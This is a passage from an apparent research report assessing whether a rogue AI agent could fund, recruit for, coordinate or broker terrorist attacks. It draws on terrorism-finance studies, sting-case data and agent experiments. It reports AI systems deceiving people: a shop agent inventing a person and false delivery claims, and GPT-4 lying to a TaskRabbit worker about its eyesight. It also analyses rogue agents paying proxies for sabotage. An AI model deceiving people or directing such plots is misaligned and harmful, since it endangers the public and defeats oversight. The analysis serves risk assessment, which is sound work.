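All of this assumes that an AI agent can run a long project competently, and there the evidence is mixed and ages quickly.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It found suppliers and answered customers, but it lost money, selling goods for less than they cost and letting staff talk it into discounts. It also invented a conversation with a person who did not exist and claimed that it would deliver orders in person. When the companies repeated the experiment later that year with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money, but customers could still talk it into foolish deals.

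AI agents have improved faster at bookkeeping than at judging people. This is a weakness in a would-be handler, whose contacts include undercover officers with years of practice at being believed.

In another 2025 project, AI Village, several agents organised a real event. It drew 23 people to a park in San Francisco, and a human volunteer helped run it. The agents also spent hours on a mailing list that one of them had made up. So by mid-2025, agents could already get a group of people to gather in one place, but these were curious members of the public who had been told that AI agents were inviting them, and they risked little by attending.

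The 2026 results, such as Palisade's self-copying agent and the break-in at Hugging Face, are more impressive but less relevant. In hacking and self-copying, an agent learns within seconds whether an attempt worked. An agent directing a plotter may wait days for a reply, and the reply may be false. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an agent had to keep an unreliable, frightened person working on something difficult and dangerous for several months, and it is hard to see how anyone could run a realistic one ethically.

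Small daily error rates add up over months. An agent with a 99% chance of getting through each day without a serious mistake, such as mixing up two plotters or inventing an accomplice, has about a 40% chance of getting through 90 days. At 99.9% a day, the chance rises to 91%. Some mistakes are recoverable, but one that frightens the plotter or sends a message to the wrong person may not be. An agent running many plots at once could ruin most of them and still have one succeed, although each failure would leave the police with a frightened witness and a set of messages.

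Better models will make these mistakes less often, but that will also help an attacker who downloads the same model and asks it to keep him to a schedule. His agent would also have an easier job than the rogue one, since he can tell it what he did that day and correct its mistakes. A rogue agent has to work out what happened and what it got wrong from the messages of a man who may be lying to it, or who may have been an FBI employee from the start.

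## Whether money holds attackers back

An agent that is bad at judging people could still pay them. A rogue agent might have money to spare, which a local model doesn't provide. CTED, the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate, notes that how terrorists finance themselves varies considerably with their circumstances and goals. The effect of extra money would vary too. Someone planning a stabbing needs very little, a group trying to develop a chemical weapon may need millions, and someone with no followers might use money to hire strangers.

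### The price of an attack

In *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (2015), Oftedal used court documents and press reports to study 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. She estimated that three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. The most common source of money was the members' wages and savings, followed by petty crime. Half the cells paid for everything themselves, and only one in four received money from an international group such as al-Qaeda. In some of the cheapest attacks, the only expense was a knife or an axe from a local shop.

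Outside funding became rarer after 2001, probably in part because governments tightened financial controls, and more cells relied on legal income instead. This suggests many plotters could manage without a sponsor. But Oftedal studied only the 40 cells with the best-documented plots, out of 110 known from the period, and a group that gave up early for lack of money would probably not be among those 40.

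The low cost of past attacks could also mean that attackers plan only what they can afford. If a man with $500 plans a $500 attack, researchers will record a cheap attack even if he wanted a more expensive one. The best evidence against this explanation is that some very cheap attacks have killed many people. The costs below come from the Washington Institute's *Follow the Money* (2008) and, for September 11, from the staff of the 9/11 Commission.

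| Attack | Estimated cost | People killed, excluding attackers |
|---|---|---|
| USS Cole, Yemen, 2000 | About $10,000 | 17 |
| September 11, 2001 | $400,000–500,000 | Nearly 3,000 |
| Madrid trains, 2004 | About $10,000 | 191 |
| London transport, 2005 | About $15,000 | 52 |

These estimates leave out some costs. According to another Washington Institute analysis, the Madrid figure seems to exclude living costs and training for the more than 20 people involved. Estimates for individual attacks also exclude the cost of al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan. Still, most plotters already have somewhere to live, so they only need to raise the extra cost of the attack.

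September 11 is the obvious example of an attack that needed a sponsor, but money did not limit the plotters. Roth, Greenburg and Wille estimate in *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* that al-Qaeda was raising about $30 million a year, so the plot cost less than 2% of its annual income. In the days before the attack, the hijackers returned about $26,000 to the man in the United Arab Emirates who had helped fund them.

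In the United States, the hijackers spent their money mainly on flight training, travel and living expenses. A rogue agent could pay for similar things. If it gave a plotter $2,000 a month for six months so that he could leave his job and work on an attack full time, the payments would come to $12,000, more than most of the plots Oftedal studied cost in total. The money might keep a few people going who would otherwise run out of savings, but it wouldn't prevent others from stopping because they have children or lose their nerve.

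Money would help much less with simple attacks. Lutchman needed $40 from an FBI informant, which shows that someone can be too poor even for a simple attack, but his other difficulties were greater.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. When it announced its latest survey of terrorist financing, FATF (2025) warned that many countries still do not fully understand how terrorists raise money. According to SFM's *FATF report highlights alarming evolution in terrorist financing methods*, FATF also found that younger people increasingly fund themselves through petty crime, online gaming, small appeals for donations and social media. Teenagers have less money than adults, so a gift from a rogue AI agent would help them more, but both can already afford a kitchen knife.

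### What a fortune bought Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground, is the best test of whether money can buy a more ambitious weapon. Its net worth rose from about $4.3 million in 1989 to more than $1 billion in 1995, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The cult claimed about 50,000 members worldwide by then. It also had legal protection that few terrorists have, because Japan recognised it as a religion in 1989 and the authorities were very reluctant to investigate religious groups.

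The cult's trained scientists spent millions of dollars on biological weapons laboratories, according to RANE's *Bioterrorism Sudden Death Overtime* (2007). They carried out several biological attacks on a major metropolitan area over three years, and nobody noticed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls theirs the most extensive biological weapons programme by a non-state group yet discovered.

Its chemical programme did produce a weapon that killed people. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, records that a sarin attack in Matsumoto in June 1994 killed seven people, and that the attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 eventually killed thirteen and injured more than 5,500. The toll was terrible, but tiny beside the world-ending catastrophe that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, had in mind. The Madrid bombers killed more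 than nine times as many people as the two attacks combined, for a small fraction of the money.

Aum's management explains much of the failure. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. They found that its hierarchy gave the weapons programmes money and protection but also distorted them. Secrecy kept the cult from using skills it could otherwise have found, and fear of the police interrupted the work. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blamed unchallenged fantastical thinking, ideological limits and capricious leaders.

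Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found similar problems in much larger programmes. She compared the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes with smaller ones run by South Africa and Aum. In all of them, success depended on information and expertise, but also on how managers organised the work and whether specialists could learn from one another. Secrecy made that learning harder because specialists could not talk freely.

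Aum therefore shows that money isn't enough, but not that it is unnecessary. Bleek concludes that failure did not deter Aum, but a poor cult could not have built those laboratories or kept working after so many failures. There may be a skilled, willing scientist who lacks only the money for a laboratory. An agent's money would matter a great deal to that person, but the agent would have to find them, and there may be nobody like that in a given year.

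Could AI now supply the skill and management that Aum lacked? In a George Mason University podcast (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new technologies, including AI, don't remove the knowledge barrier, because using them requires new expertise. Her argument is stronger for specialised laboratory software than for a chatbot that answers in plain language. A local model can also let a secretive group recruit fewer advisers, but it can't easily supply the practical skills that colleagues teach each other in the laboratory.

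A rogue agent with money could influence a group by refusing to pay, which a local model cannot do. A sponsor that paid only for real progress might have kept Aum's scientists away from some of their leader's wilder ideas. But it would have to know what progress they were making. An agent that receives only messages could not easily tell from a photograph whether a laboratory was working, and people whose income depended on good news would have a strong incentive to report it whether or not it was true.

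### Islamic State's chemical weapons

Islamic State controlled a city, which even Aum never did. After capturing Mosul in 2014, it set up improvised laboratories in residential neighbourhoods and brought together foreigners with technical training and Iraqis who had worked on earlier chemical weapons. It could also take industrial chemicals and equipment from the places it controlled.

Columb Strack, an analyst at IHS Markit, described the programme for the Combating Terrorism Center in 2017. His company's records listed at least 76 chemical attacks over three years, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria. The reports came from local news and social media, and many had not been independently confirmed. The group mostly used chlorine and low-grade mustard agent, and there was no public evidence that it had made a nerve agent such as the sarin Aum used.

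Islamic State's chemical attacks did more to frighten and delay enemy soldiers than to kill them, and were no deadlier than the group's ordinary weapons. By early 2017, the group was getting a similar effect from small commercial drones, which were cheaper and easier to use. American forces had captured a leading figure in the chemical programme a year earlier, and his information led to airstrikes on people and workshops. After Islamic State lost Mosul in the summer of 2017, Strack found no further chemical attacks up to October, although American officials believed the group was assembling a new team near the Syria-Iraq border.

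The programme's rise and fall followed the group's control of Mosul more closely than any change in its income. A rogue agent could send a chemist money but could not give him a city where no police would look for his laboratory. Strack also thinks analysts have sometimes overstated how much expertise the group's recruits brought. Aum had better-trained scientists and Islamic State had more freedom to work, but neither produced a weapon that killed as many people as its leaders wanted.

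### Strangers who commit sabotage for pay

Money seems to help attackers more when they use it to hire other people. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, people working for Russian intelligence have used messaging apps, especially Telegram, to hire strangers across Europe for sabotage and arson. Many recruits never met the person paying them, and some apparently did not know whom they were working for.

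The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, counted 12 Russian attacks in Europe in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Just over a quarter targeted transport, another quarter targeted government, and most of the rest targeted infrastructure and industry. The Associated Press, using a wider definition, had mapped 145 incidents by December 2025 that Western officials linked to Russia or its allies, from vandalism to arson and bomb plots. Both totals depend on officials' attributions and include some acts by people other than paid proxies. Russia denies responsibility.

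In March 2024, arsonists set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old small-time drug dealer, had arranged the attack with someone using an account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, and had recruited other men to carry it out. The person using the account reportedly complained afterwards that Earl had acted too soon and said he would not get the full payment. A British court jailed him for 17 years. In May 2024, a Ukrainian teenager started a fire at an Ikea shop in Vilnius after his handlers promised him €10,000 and a BMW, according to Lithuanian prosecutors.

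Ukraine has had many more cases. Its security service said in 2025 that it had detained more than 700 people since 2024 over sabotage, arson and bombings, about a quarter of them minors.

These cases are the strongest evidence that a rogue agent could cause physical harm through people it never meets. The paymaster doesn't need the right appearance, a battlefield record or a reputation for piety, and recruits don't have to believe in a cause. An AI agent could write the messages and send the money. Sabotage by proxy suits even an agent that judges people badly, because it can hire replacements for the recruits it loses.

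But nobody outside Russian intelligence knows how many people it approached for each one who agreed, or how many of those who agreed took some money and disappeared. The handlers also had state officers to choose targets and, in some cases, people to supply explosives. An AI agent working alone would have to arrange that through more strangers.

### From arson to mass murder

Offering to pay doesn't end the shortage of people willing to commit mass murder. Most paid proxies have burned buildings and vehicles, sprayed slogans or watched military sites. Someone recruited for these crimes can tell himself that nobody will get hurt and that he will be able to spend his fee. Someone who shoots into a crowd will probably die or spend his life in prison, so even a very large fee is of little use to him unless he wants it for his family.

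Some people kill strangers for money. Criminal networks, particularly in Sweden, have used messaging apps to hire teenagers for shootings and bombings. A Europol task force on this kind of violence reported 193 arrests in its first six months. Of those arrested, 63 were suspected of carrying out or planning attacks and 84 of recruiting others. The usual target is one person or address in a dispute between gangs. A hired killer may think of his victim as another criminal, but he can't easily think of a train full of passengers that way. The gangs can also offer status, and threaten recruits who change their minds, in ways that an agent with no local members could not.

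The most troubling exception is the March 2024 attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, in which gunmen killed more than 140 people. In footage released by Russian media, one suspect said that someone on Telegram had promised him about half a million roubles, then worth a little over $5,000. If that is true, a modest payment helped persuade him to take part knowingly in mass murder.

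That confession is weak evidence on its own, because the suspects showed signs of torture and the Russian authorities had reasons to present them as mercenaries working for somebody else. Islamic State claimed the attack and released video that the gunmen had filmed, so at least some of them may have wanted to carry it out anyway, with the money covering expenses or overcoming a last hesitation. A rogue agent's money might therefore have most effect on people who already have some sympathy for the cause.

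A recruit may also not know what he is helping to do. Somebody who posts a parcel, for example, may know very little about it. In July 2024, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at freight sites in Germany, Poland and Britain. Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence, and the head of Germany's domestic intelligence service said that one parcel could have brought down an aircraft if it had ignited in flight.

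In March 2025, a bomb killed a 17-year-old and badly injured his 15-year-old friend as they carried it in the Ukrainian city of Ivano-Frankivsk. The boys had agreed to carry out an attack, but not a suicide attack. Ukraine's security service says that Russian handlers had promised them about $1,700 and set off the bomb remotely.

These incidents suggest that a paymaster who can't find willing killers could, at least in principle, deceive people into helping. But deception only removes the need for a willing courier. Someone else still has to make the device and understand the plan, and Western officials say a state intelligence service did this for the parcels. A rogue agent could perhaps use its model to work out a plan, but it would still need a skilled person to make the device, and that person would know enough to refuse.

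Money would therefore help a rogue agent most clearly with arson and sabotage, and in some cases with the murder of individuals. There is much less evidence that it would help with mass murder, and the best example involves people whom a terrorist group claimed as its own.

### How much money agents can make

Agents can pay people only if they earn more than they spend on computing. Claude's office shop lost money in 2025, and the self-funding criminal agent that Symantec found in 2026 had no confirmed victims. Agents may do better at theft than at running a shop. In December 2025, researchers reported an Anthropic test in which agents searched for flaws in 2,849 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In a simulation, GPT-5 found two previously unknown flaws that would have let it take $3,694. The search cost $3,476, so it would have made $218.

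Newer models would probably do better, but the owners of such programs can use the same models to find and fix flaws before a thief exploits them. Competition would also limit income from ordinary work. If one agent can sell a service profitably, so can thousands of others, and the price will fall towards the cost of the computing. An agent using hijacked machines would not pay that cost, so it would have an advantage until somebody cleaned the machines.

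Even modest earnings would be enough to fund cheap attacks. If 1,000 agents each made a profit of $10 a day (an invented figure), they would have $3.65 million a year, enough for 365 plots at $10,000 each. That is far more than Sageman's figure of 22 jihadist plotters a year, so the agents would run out of people to fund long before they ran out of money, unless paying people also produced more attackers.

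Some evidence suggests that agents can hire people for harmless jobs. During safety testing before its release in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 falsely told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight and persuaded him to solve a test designed to keep out bots. Researchers gave the model some help, and the worker could do the job from his computer.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents offer people money for errands in the physical world. A Wired reporter who signed up found that much of the work was publicity for AI companies and that there were people behind at least some of the agents. Hiring a person through the site can be as simple for an agent as using any other online service, but this isn't evidence that agents can get illegal work done, because someone who will deliver flowers for an AI may call the police if it asks them to start a fire.

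No AI agent is publicly known to have hired anyone for a violent attack on its own initiative. If agents could do so, a would-be attacker might gain less than one would expect. He can already buy supplies himself, and an agent he ran could contact proxies for him if he had a few thousand dollars to offer. A rogue agent's money would add more if there were no committed attacker and the agent had to assemble a plot entirely from hired strangers. That kind of plot would also be the hardest to run, because nobody in it would care whether it succeeded.

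### What payments reveal

Money from outside also connects the plotter to whoever sent it. Roth and colleagues found that the September 11 hijackers left a paper trail linking them to each other and to their funders. Banks did not notice it in time because their controls were designed to catch drug money and large frauds, and the hijackers' transactions looked routine. But after the attacks, American agencies found that following al-Qaeda's money was a very effective way to locate its members and disrupt plots, although cutting the money off completely was essentially impossible.

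If an agent funded many people, investigators who identified one recipient might be able to trace the sender, and then other recipients who had never heard of the first. Most cryptocurrencies keep a permanent public record of transfers, and recipients usually have to go through a business to get cash. Even the $700 that Jalloh's relative gave to the handler's contact was another transaction for investigators to find.

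Self-funded attackers are harder to find through their finances, but not impossible. RUSI's *A New Normal* disputes the common belief that attackers who act alone or in small cells leave no useful financial intelligence. Their purchases and changes in spending may still be informative to a bank or an investigator who knows the context. A payment from an unknown source would be another sign they could notice.

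A gift of money can make a cheap attack less likely to succeed. Suppose a man has $300, needs $100, and has a 20% chance of succeeding. Another $10,000 doesn't change that chance if he keeps the same plan. If accepting the money gives the police a one-in-ten chance of catching him when they otherwise would not have, his chance of success falls to 18%. He might use the money to attempt something deadlier, but he would then need more skill and probably more time, and would have to explain to anyone who knew him where the money came from.

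## Why extremists distrust unknown contacts online

A man planning an attack gets a message from a stranger who admires him and offers advice and money. The offer may help him if the stranger is sincere, but accepting it will probably put him in prison if the stranger is a police officer. He can't tell which from the message, because either could have written it.

### Why words prove so little

In *The recruiter's dilemma*, Hegghammer (2013) treats recruitment as a game of trust. A terrorist recruiter wants people who are willing to fight, loyal and careful, but he can't observe those qualities directly, so he looks for outward signs of them. Spies will copy any sign they can, so the useful ones are those that a genuine recruit can give and an impostor can't. For example, anyone can write "fluent Finnish" on a job application, but only someone who knows the language can chat in it for ten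 minutes.

Declarations of support for violence are weak evidence of commitment, because an informant can easily make them, and so can an extremist who wants his friends' approval but would never act.

The same reasoning applies to a plotter judging a stranger, and probability theory makes it exact:

odds that the contact is genuine, after a message = odds before it × (chance that a genuine contact would send it ÷ chance that the police would send it)

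If genuine helpers and undercover police would send the same message equally often, receiving it doesn't help an extremist tell them apart. For example, if 20 genuine helpers and 80 undercover accounts (invented figures) were looking for people like him, a contact who sent a convincing message would still have a four in five chance of being the police.

Hegghammer applied his theory to al-Qaeda's branch in Saudi Arabia between 2002 and 2006. The group published online magazines that invited readers to write in, and its members used radical forums, yet he found no account of anyone joining through the internet. Its leaders apologised to supporters for having to turn down their online offers, and told them to form their own cells. One man grew so frustrated looking for accomplices that he carried out an attack alone. Today he could get advice and encouragement from a local model without needing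 anyone to trust him.

Islamic State's handlers later dealt routinely with strangers online because a handler in Syria lost very little by trusting the wrong person, whereas a recruiter in Riyadh could go to prison. A rogue agent would be in much the same position as the handler. The recruit still risked everything when dealing with a handler, and an attacker dealing with a rogue agent would likewise bear nearly all the danger of a mistake.

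Hegghammer also remarks that a recruit who needs a lot of persuasion is by definition untrustworthy. If so, an experienced recruiter would turn away the people an AI agent had won over after months of argument.

### Secrecy against control

Trust is also a problem after somebody has joined. According to a review by Marone (2014), Shapiro argues in *The terrorist's dilemma* that terrorist leaders have to delegate work to people whose aims differ somewhat from their own, and that monitoring or punishing those people takes resources and is risky. Leaders who want more control usually have to accept less secrecy. Shapiro's evidence includes 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups.

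Neither a plotter nor a rogue agent could easily check what the other said. The agent would need progress reports to determine whether its help was working, and the plotter would want to know what the agent stored and who else it was talking to. These exchanges would add to the record of the plot. A plotter who runs his own agent can instead read its notes and change its instructions.

Marone points out that the Provisional IRA fits the theory badly, because it reorganised in the late 1970s and became more secure and efficient without losing much control. Shapiro replies that the group had adopted new "organizational technology", which he thinks is rare among terrorists. An attacker-run agent might be another example, because it can do some of an accomplice's work but the police can't persuade it to inform on its owner. A rogue agent would be more like another accomplice, with aims the plotter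 doesn't set.

### How often the police are involved

American court cases suggest that extremists have good reason to fear unknown contacts online. *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, 2016) covers defendants of every ideology, while *Race, Entrapment, and Manufacturing "Homegrown Terrorism"* (Aziz, 2023) covers only Muslims. Courthouse News reported Fordham Law School's figures on Islamic State cases in 2016, and the GW Program on Extremism's *ISIS in America* (2023) gives later figures.

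| Source | Cases | Share involving informants or undercover agents |
|---|---|---|
| Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk | 580 terrorism cases in the 13 years after September 2001 | 55% |
| Aziz | 646 federal cases against Muslims, 2001–2021 | At least 45%, counting only stings |
| Courthouse News | Islamic State cases up to 2016 | 59%, and 71% of cases about domestic plots |
| GW Program on Extremism | 246 people charged over Islamic State, up to March 2023 | 57% |

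In some of these cases, according to Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, the informant only passed on a tip. A narrower estimate, from a study reported in the Taipei Times (2014), is that about 30% of terrorism cases since 2001 were stings in which an informant played an active part. BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis* reports that the journalist Trevor Aaronson counted 158 defendants charged after stings and found that an FBI-controlled provocateur had started the plot in 49 of those cases.

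The 55% figure covers only people whom prosecutors charged, and talking to an informant makes a charge much more likely, so it can't be read as the share of an extremist's unknown contacts who work for the police. Most strangers on an extremist forum are probably extremists who only talk. Very few of them would help with a mass killing, so police probably make up a far larger share of the people who offer to help than of forum users in general.

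Other countries give the police different powers, and these figures say little about them.

### The dispute over entrapment

In American law, entrapment means the government induced someone to commit a crime he was not already predisposed to commit. Aziz argues that the FBI has manufactured a terrorist threat by drawing vulnerable young Muslim men into plots its own informants devised. Prosecutors then use the men's extremist posts from before the sting as evidence of predisposition. She found 36 cases in which defendants claimed entrapment, and the defence failed in all of them.

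Although entrapment defences tend to fail in court, Norris (2020) found in *How Entrapment Still Matters* that entrapment claims had contributed to some partial acquittals, hung juries and unexpectedly light sentences. In 2022 a jury acquitted two men accused of plotting to kidnap the governor of Michigan, after their lawyers had argued entrapment. The jury could not agree on two others, whom a second jury convicted.

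The practice grew after September 2001, when the FBI decided to stop plots as early as possible and loosened its rules on undercover work. *Explaining the Emergence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Investigations* (Norris, 2019) cites former FBI agent Michael German, who says that anyone proposing such operations in the 1990s would have been sent for psychological counselling.

Defenders of stings reply that some of the targets were plainly dangerous. *Mother Jones Report Scrubs Facts of Terrorists*, a partisan response to Aaronson's work, gives the example of Waad Ramadan Alwan. Investigators had found his fingerprints on an unexploded bomb in Iraq dating from 2005, four years before he met an informant in the United States.

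Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk checked each informant case for 20 possible signs of entrapment. Excluding 53 cases with no signs, they found an average of 5.3 per case, with 6.3 in jihadist cases and 2.8 in right-wing ones. They relied partly on news reports and unproven allegations, which may have raised the count, though missing information may have lowered it. They estimated that only about 5% of the jihadist cases with informants had probably stopped a genuine threat.

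If most of these defendants would not have attacked anyone on their own, a real recruiter could probably have drawn some of them in too, so the estimate is less reassuring about rogue agents than about the defendants.

### Services and personas that belong to the police

The police can also secretly run a whole service. From 2019 to 2021, the FBI, with help from the Australian police and others, ran ANOM, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. An informant who had been developing the phone offered it to the FBI and then to distributors he already knew. The distributors sold it to people they trusted, without knowing that the police were reading the messages. By the time the police revealed the operation in June 2021, more than 12,000 devices had been distributed and the police had collected about 27 million messages. They announced more than 800 arrests.

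ANOM's customers were mostly drug traffickers and other organised criminals, not terrorists. But the operation shows that a friend who says a rogue agent is safe may be sincere and still wrong, as ANOM's sellers were.

Police forces have begun to buy AI personas too. In April 2025, 404 Media's *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported that American police departments near the Mexican border were paying for Overwatch, a product that uses invented online characters to talk to suspects, who could include traffickers, "radicalized" activists and college protesters. Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*, relaying a report in Wired, describes a $360,000 contract that allowed Pinal County, Arizona, up to 50 personas. One character in the company's material was a 25-year-old from Michigan with parents from Yemen.

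404 Media called the technology unproven, and it had led to no known arrests by the summer of 2024. Even if it works poorly, it can affect how extremists see an AI that writes to them, because there is a documented case of police paying for such an AI and none of a rogue agent trying to help a terrorist.

If rogue agents started recruiting, the police would have a reason to copy them. *An Information Operations Theory of Domestic Counterterrorism Efforts*, which defends stings, argues that they must mimic actual terrorist recruiting to identify the right people. An officer may struggle to pass as a veteran of a foreign war, but can imitate a rogue agent by running the same open-weight model with similar instructions, which will produce much the same writing.

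### What extremists tell one another

Extremists warned each other about surveillance long before chatbots. Around 2015, researchers for the Combating Terrorism Center read more than 40 conversations about digital security on jihadist forums. Users with technical knowledge regularly told others that popular services were insecure and that governments were watching them. The researchers also noticed that people differed in how skillfully they could follow this sort of advice.

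The far right has its own slang for the same fear. Forum users accuse anyone who calls too openly for violence of being a "fed", and they call writing such posts "fedposting". When organisers planned a rally in Washington in September 2021 to support people charged over the attack on the Capitol, the Proud Boys and others told their followers to stay away because it might be a trap, and few people came.

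Less is known about what extremists think of AI. In 2023, Tech Against Terrorism reported that an Islamic State support group had published a guide to using generative AI securely, which suggests that its members wanted to use AI but worried about who else could see what they typed. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, objected to the politics of mainstream chatbots and built its own, including one that imitated Hitler. Both groups objected to other people's control of AI. A local model largely resolves that objection, but a rogue agent does so only for someone who believes that nobody controls it, which an extremist has no way to verify.

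These are the views of people who write guides and post warnings. Many of their readers may ignore them.

### The choice from the attacker's side

A local model does not send a plotter's conversations to anyone, so he does not have to persuade himself that another party is on his side. Whoever published the uncensored model could still have altered it to give bad advice, and the police may find the conversations if they seize his computer.

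Even a genuine rogue agent could get a plotter arrested. It may be running on a hijacked machine whose owner has noticed the intrusion, so that someone is already reading the messages. The police may also take over a copy and leave it running, as they have done with other criminal services. In 2017 the Dutch police seized Hansa, an online drug market, and ran it for about four weeks while its customers kept trading. A plotter who had dealt safely with an agent for a year would still have little assurance about who controls it now.

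A short calculation shows how much of this risk is worth taking. Call the plotter's chance of success with a local model p, his chance with the agent's help p′, and the added chance that contact with the agent gets him arrested q. The agent improves his prospects only if

(1 − q)p′ > p, or in other words q < 1 − p/p′

The better a plotter's local model, the less reason he has to trust a stranger online. Suppose a plotter with no other adviser has a 5% chance of success alone and a 25% chance with an agent's help if contacting it doesn't get him arrested. The agent improves his chances as long as the added risk of arrest is below 80%. If a local model has already raised his chance to 20%, the agent helps only if that risk is below 20%. These figures are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

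Accepting a rogue agent's help could therefore easily leave a cautious plotter worse off. If he ignores it, he gains roughly nothing. He may also become more suspicious of people he meets online, since any of them could now be an agent or the police, and that could keep some real accomplices from working together.

The result is different for someone who would never act alone, because his p is zero. An agent that draws him into a plot adds some risk even if the police catch nine in ten people like him.

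### People who confide anyway

Plenty of extremists are not cautious. Nearly all the defendants in the sting cases trusted someone they should not have, and Lutchman and Jalloh did so while in touch with a real handler. Many of the attackers who used AI typed their questions into ordinary commercial chatbots.

People may even confide more readily in a machine than in a person. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues reported an experiment in which an animated interviewer asked people about personal matters. Those who believed a computer was running the interviewer were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a human was, probably because they did not expect a computer to judge them.

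A rogue agent would probably find it harder to gain an extremist's trust than this evidence suggests. The people in the experiment had no reason to fear prison. Chail, who told his Replika companion that he was an assassin, had opened the app himself, and Lutchman wrote to his handler first. It is easier to trust a contact one has chosen than a stranger who offers unprompted to help commit a crime, as an undercover officer would.

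But informants do make the first approach, and it often works. The study in the Taipei Times describes informants joining mosques and community gatherings and coaxing people towards plots. Unlike an AI agent, they could meet their targets in person.

### Whether the trusting are the least capable

If careful plotters avoid unknown agents, only careless ones will use them, and they are likely to be careless about other things too. By this argument, rogue agents would attract many would-be attackers but few who could succeed.

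American Islamic State defendants seem to fit the description. In the Center on National Security's *FBI undercover stings foil terrorist plots* (2019), the center's director, Karen Greenberg, says that a third of them lived with their parents and only a handful had any link to the group's members overseas. She also says there is little sign of organised terrorism outside the undercover cases. Aziz describes several sting defendants as incompetent or mentally unstable.

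That is weaker support than it appears, because the police chose whom to approach. If informants look for isolated and troubled men, as Aziz believes, the men they catch will be isolated and troubled whether or not such people are unusually trusting. The data leave out competent people whom no informant approached.

Some capable people also trusted the wrong contact. Alwan had apparently helped make bombs in a war, yet he agreed to work for an informant, loading what he thought were weapons for al-Qaeda in Iraq. ANOM's users included professional smugglers who had stayed in business for years and paid for the phones because they were careful. Intelligence officers make this mistake too. In 2009 the CIA invited Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor it believed was spying on al-Qaeda, to a base in Afghanistan, where he blew himself up and killed seven of the agency's people.

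Trust and competence are therefore probably related, but only weakly. In another invented example, 40 of 100 plotters are competent and half of all 100 would trust an unknown agent. If the two traits were unrelated, 20 competent plotters would trust it. If competent plotters were only half as likely as the others to trust it, 12 or 13 still would. The drop would be greater among the most competent plotters. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, spent years preparing alone, and it is hard to imagine him sharing his plans with an unknown account.

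The selection argument also matters less when an attack needs little competence. The two teenagers who murdered the priest in Normandy had only just met online. Trusting each other was reckless, since either could have been a police officer, but they still carried out the attack.

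## Connecting attackers who do not know one another

The two teenagers in Normandy could attack together because they had found each other online, probably through Kassim's circle. Brokering means connecting people with different skills or resources, or timing separate acts to coincide. A local model can't do this because it is in contact only with its own user. An attacker-run agent could contact other people, but it would start with no more contacts than its owner has. A rogue agent already in touch with many would-be attackers might notice that one of them has what another lacks.

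### What a broker could add

If a complicated attack requires three unrelated things, and one would-be attacker in ten has each of them, only one in 1,000 would have all three. A group of 100 would probably contain nobody who could act alone, but about ten people would have each thing, enough in principle for ten teams.

These figures are invented, and ten teams is the maximum, because the members of each team would also have to live within reach of one another, want to attack the same target and be willing to trust strangers. There may also be too few people to match. If Sageman's 22 jihadist plotters a year had these traits at the rates assumed here, about two people in the West would have each trait.

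Local models reduce the gain further, because a plotter with a good model has less need of an accomplice who contributes only knowledge. A broker would still help the plotter find people with practised skill, equipment or access to a particular place.

If five people in different cities each have a 20% chance of carrying out an attack, they will carry out one on average, whether or not they agree on a date. The chance that at least two succeed is about 26%. Attacks on the same day would probably cause more fear, and the first would give the police less time to prevent the others. But anyone who was ready early would have to wait, and at the invented discovery rate used earlier, 20% a month, the police would find 36% of such people in two months.

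Human extremists already broker some of these connections. LBC's *Inside the Islamic State-supporting forum helping would-be terrorists target Christmas markets*, published in November 2026, describes a forum where strangers ask for help with attacks and other users offer to continue in private. To add anything, a rogue agent would have to improve on such forums. It might match people who would never post such a request in front of other users. Posting there is not very safe, since LBC's reporters also got into the forum.

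Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with coordination on a larger scale, by shortening the decades of training, supplies and funding it takes to build a network of armed proxies. This is one of three ways they examine in which conflicts other than those between great powers could make catastrophic terrorism worse. They are least confident about this one because there is no precedent for AI enabling groups to coordinate in a way that was previously infeasible.

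### Why some movements avoid connections

Many violent movements have deliberately kept their supporters apart. Louis Beam, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, popularised leaderless resistance in an essay published in 1983 and again in 1992. He argued that a single informant could destroy an organisation with a chain of command, and that individuals and very small cells should therefore act without orders, taking their direction from shared beliefs and public events.

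Radical environmentalists and animal rights activists organised themselves in a similar way, which may be one reason the authorities stopped none of the property attacks that Strom and colleagues left out of their count. But small cells have the same weakness on a smaller scale. A group that carried out arson attacks in the western United States from the mid-1990s was exposed years later, when one member agreed to record his conversations with the others.

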